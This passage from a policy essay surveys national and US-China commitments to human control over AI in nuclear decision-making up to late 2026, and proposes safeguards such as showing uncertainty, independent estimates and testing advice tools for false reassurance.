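China's leaders speak openly about military AI but not about its nuclear uses. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI had gone from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, and cited strikes in the Iran war. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* quotes him and cites the researcher Lora Saalman, who sees signs that both China and the United States are bringing AI further into nuclear and related systems.

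Outsiders aren't even sure who can order a nuclear launch in China. AI Frontiers says that only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, currently Xi Jinping, can do so, while SIPRI thinks a collective body may have to agree. If outsiders can't establish who gives the order, they are unlikely to learn which software informed it. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the White House under President Biden, calls each country's integration of AI into its armed forces "a well-kept secret".

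### What states have promised

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review made one of the earliest and broadest American commitments. It promised that people would take part in every essential step of "informing and executing decisions by the President" about starting or stopping nuclear use. Chris McGuire, another former official, tells ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that he suggested a pledge on nuclear decision-making in 2021 and that Pentagon staff found the idea weird. He thinks it got into the review almost because they had more important things to argue about. Britain and France made similar commitments in 2022.

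The statement by Biden and Xi in November 2024 is narrower. BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reports that the two leaders affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", but the word "informing" does not appear. Vaddi says he wouldn't call it an agreement, since the two governments only included the same sentence in their accounts of a meeting, but he considers even that a success with China.

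SIPRI wrote in June 2025 that just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states, presumably five, had explicitly promised human control. In August 2026 Jensen and colleagues counted seven that had done so "in some form": the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are Israel and North Korea. The counts probably differ partly because they were made more than a year apart and partly because they applied different standards. Russia, for example, told the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that human judgement plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear activities, according to Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. That could mean that a person makes every judgement that matters, or only the last one.

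In late 2025 the United Nations General Assembly passed a resolution about the risks of bringing AI into nuclear command and control. The United States and Russia voted against it, and such resolutions are not binding. Under the American defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, it is US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires "positive human actions". The act covers how weapons function, how orders are verified and how the decision is carried out, but not the analysis on which the president relies.

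Trump's national-security memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster and to keep it reliable and controllable. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn't know that yet* (2026), the memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomy in weapons. A tool that advises on a strike isn't necessarily a weapon, so a rule about autonomous weapons might not cover it.

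The latest commitments come from talks between the United States and China. After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI. The next exchange was due by November. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that neither measure has any means of enforcement or verification, and it treats both as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a November speech that the dialogue had been launched, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models and of keeping human judgement in command.

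Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This agreement covers far more than nuclear weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it is not in any written statement from the talks. Xi himself expressed a more general wish that AI should remain under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), which cites Chinese state media.

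Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration that day. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they repeated that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no date. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) does not include AI in its list of what they agreed on.

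### Advice that keeps every promise

Suppose a program estimates a 0.5 percent chance that an enemy could retaliate after a disarming strike. An analyst copies the figure into an assessment, a general presents it to the president, and the president orders the strike. Because humans made and carried out the decision, the president has honoured the statement by Biden and Xi and the understanding reached in Shenzhen. Neither would have prevented the strike, even if the true chance of retaliation was 20 percent.

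The 2022 American wording comes closest to covering this case because it mentions informing the president. But it requires only that a human take part, and the analyst, the planner and the general all did. It doesn't require any of them to check where the figure came from.

Some of this gap is deliberate. McGuire says people often misquote the policy as a ban on AI in nuclear command and control, which he considers "profoundly wrong". He wants AI throughout the system because it could improve warning and detection, with only the decision to use the weapons reserved for the president. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* goes further, arguing that a decision-support tool could compare the military effects and civilian harm of different options for a president with only minutes to choose. A ban on AI advice would lose these benefits and might leave a president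 with less information than before.

States could instead specify what the human must be able to do. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for turning the broad political principle into operational safeguards. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants Washington and Beijing to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control" so they can't use the same words to justify different amounts of automation. The Irregular Warfare Center reports that none of the three largest nuclear powers has agreed on such a definition. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on what machines recommend.

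### Safeguards and the time they take

The quickest remedy is for tools to show their uncertainty and assumptions. A tool could report that the chance of retaliation is 0.5 percent if its tracking of the enemy's submarines is right and 20 percent if it is wrong, instead of reporting only the 0.5 percent. A president can read that in seconds, and would then have to ask how good the tracking is. Even a small doubt about it could be enough to rule out a strike.

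American intelligence agencies have long required their human analysts to explain their uncertainty and to separate assumptions from evidence, with mixed results. In 2011 Barack Obama's advisers gave him estimates ranging from about 40 to 95 percent that Osama bin Laden was in a house in Pakistan. Obama treated the odds as even, and later complained that he had been getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". A range helps only if the leader also learns why the estimates differ.

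The second safeguard is an independent estimate by people who have not seen the machine's answer. Seeing it first may pull them towards it, as happened to some of the cadets when an adviser contradicted them. Governments have often tried independent estimates without AI. In 1976 the CIA gave a panel of outside experts, including Paul Nitze, the same intelligence on Soviet forces as its own analysts. The panel, known as Team B, reached much more alarming conclusions, many of which later proved exaggerated. A second estimate can therefore be worse than the first, but it can still show a leader that the evidence allows more than one answer. Team B took months, whereas a small group of analysts reviewed the evidence before the bin Laden raid in days.

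Evaluators have to test for false reassurance before a crisis. They could give a tool several hundred simulated enemies whose surviving forces they know, and count how often it wrongly predicts that a strike would succeed. If it made no such mistake in 300 independent tests, they could be 95 percent confident that its error rate on similar cases was below about 1 percent (0.99 to the 300th power is about 5 percent). The tests would take weeks or months, but none of a president's time. Evaluators would learn little from them about how the tool would perform against an enemy with countermeasures they had not imagined, and they would have to repeat the tests whenever the model changed.

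No government is known to have published such a test of a nuclear advice tool. The nearest public equivalent is Payne's tournament, where forecasts of the opponent's next move were fairly good on average but included some serious underestimates. Such a test should therefore report false reassurances separately from false alarms. A tool that made one mistake of each kind in a hundred would look balanced, but the two errors push a leader towards war in different circumstances.

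The oldest safeguard is to brief leaders on what nuclear weapons do. A committee regularly briefed Eisenhower and Kennedy on what a nuclear war would do, until Lyndon Johnson abolished it in 1965. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel to study the effects of nuclear war, though Britain, France and Russia voted against it. The panel is due to report in 2027. A peacetime briefing might take an hour or two, but nobody knows how often a president would need a reminder.

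Slovic and his colleagues propose listing "do not launch" beside a president's strike options, which would be very easy to do. In Weiner's survey experiment, listing it led more people to hold back, though a president presumably already knows that waiting is possible.

The time available to check a tool's estimate depends on who strikes first. A president warned of incoming missiles might have 14 minutes to decide, or only 2, which rules out an independent estimate and probably a serious discussion of assumptions. The tool's errors about retaliation matter less then, because the president already believes an attack has begun. A president considering a disarming strike chooses when to begin, and so may have hours or days to get another team's estimate. This is also when false reassurance about the enemy's surviving weapons can do the most harm.

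AI could shorten that time. A tracking system might report that it has found all of the enemy's mobile launchers, but that they will start to move in 40 minutes. The president would then face a deadline created by the software, with no time to check whether it had missed any launchers. A rule could require an independent estimate before any first strike, even if the opportunity passed while analysts worked. The government would have to adopt the rule before a crisis, because a president who believed the system's report would have a strong reason to waive it.
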